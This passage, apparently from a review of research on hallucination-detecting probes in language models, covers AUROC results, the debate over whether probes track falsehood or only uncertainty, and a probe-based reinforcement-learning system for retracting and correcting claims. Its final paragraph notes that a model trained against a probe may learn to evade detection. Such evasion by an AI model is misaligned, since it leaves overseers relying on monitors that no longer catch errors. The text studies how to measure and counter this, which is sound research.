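| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
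| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Someone who prefers no answer to a wrong one might accept this trade-off, but Obeso and colleagues consider it impractical for ordinary use.

Stopping generation whenever the probe flags an entity would work poorly for whole biographies. If the probe has an independent 10% chance of flagging each correct entity, an entirely correct biography with 40 entities has only a 1.5% chance of being completed. The probe's score is much more useful for marking doubtful words or choosing which ones to check against a source.

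### Falsehood or doubt

A probe might detect errors because a model's activations encode that a statement is false, or only because they encode the model's uncertainty. A probe that detects only uncertainty would miss a false birthplace that the model learned from its training text, and would flag a correctly stated prize that the model never learned about.

Probes can work on text that a different model wrote, so they can't depend only on the writing model's doubt. Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture signs of factuality that models share. But the probes may still be detecting gaps in the reading model's knowledge, since different models probably lack many of the same rare facts. The probes have difficulty with text from larger models, which fits this account. Obeso and colleagues' explanation is that a larger model may write true details that a smaller one can't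 confirm.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and had two small open models complete them. They then blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of the answer changed. They called a wrong answer an *associated* error if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. An example is "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, since Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training text. All other wrong answers were *unassociated*, meaning the model had guessed without drawing much on the name.

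For Llama 3 8B, three detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers with these AUROCs:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the result is true. Their method exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because they defined associated errors by a resemblance to correct answers. The probe's 0.69 is above chance, so its input contains some information about truth, or at least about which associations tend to mislead. Still, the conclusion seems broadly right for single facts. Page views, which involve no activations, do nearly as well as the probe on unassociated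 errors.

Associated errors made up about 1% of wrong answers about the least-viewed subjects and about 29% of those about the most-viewed. Probes should therefore work best on errors about obscure people, whose biographies a careful reader would distrust anyway, and worst on plausible mistakes about celebrities.

The labels make the question harder to settle for long answers, because true but obscure details can be labeled "hallucinated". Llama may never have learned those details either. If the probe flags one, it counts as a correct detection even though the statement is true. A high AUROC can therefore come partly from agreement between the probe and the labels about what is obscure. Testing the probe on little-known facts that people have confirmed to be true would show how much.

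Some evidence suggests that probes detect more than doubt about rare facts. On mathematics problems, which have no entities to look up, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.86 for Llama-3.3-70B. Activations also contain information about errors that is missing from a model's answers to direct questions. When Obeso and colleagues prompted two Llama models to judge whether sentences from the models' own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68. Rathmayr and colleagues got 0.42 to 0.73 with direct questions, compared with 0.88 or more from the same models' hidden states.

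*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes detected errors better than chance in the tested models with more than a billion parameters, but that pushing activations in the probe's direction failed to turn false answers into true ones in all seven models tested. It should have done so if the probe had found where a model represents truth. Adding the unknown-name feature in Gemma did change the model's behaviour, but it made the model more likely to refuse, not to answer correctly. That is what one would expect if the fact is missing, because no adjustment can recover a birthplace that the model never learned.

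### Using probes to reduce errors

A probe can identify which claims a model should recheck, such as a person's birthplace, but it can't supply the correct answer. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses probes this way for Gemma-3-12B, using LongFact++ prompts.

1. One probe finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim, which removes the need for a list of entities.
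2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. If that probability exceeds 0.7, the model receives the claim in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. During training, further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labeled the training data for the probes. Using it to score every correction would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, while the probes cost about $3,800.

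The complete system, which picks the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Prasad and colleagues split this into three parts, in percentage points of the original number:

- 10 points came from the trained model, which made fewer errors even without any corrections.
- 35 points came from placing corrections in the text while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
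- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves, after subtracting any new errors they introduced.

The largest part of the gain therefore comes from errors the model never went on to make. In a biography, correcting "led the orchestra" early could prevent the model from inventing a farewell concert and a successor. Prasad and colleagues suspect a more general effect, that the model's own corrections make it more cautious. The model's answers did contain about 7% fewer claims, but that drop is too small to explain most of the gain.

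Much of the benefit doesn't require the reinforcement learning. The original Gemma, with the same probes and corrections placed in its text, had a reduction of roughly 31%. The trained model had the same reduction when the corrections were left out of its text.

About 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all the false claims. Precision was far higher than in the two-error biography above, partly because the threshold was stricter and probably also because Gemma makes many errors on these prompts. The model corrected 22% of the caught errors and properly retracted 36%, leaving 42% unresolved. Retractions count as successes here, so part of the gain comes from withdrawn claims rather than additional true ones.

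A model trained against a probe may learn to evade detection by it. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They measured the final result with Gemini instead of the probes, which is a reasonable check, but Gemini had also labelled the training data, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both the training data and the final measurement. In rare cases, repeated corrections caused the rest of the answer to degenerate.
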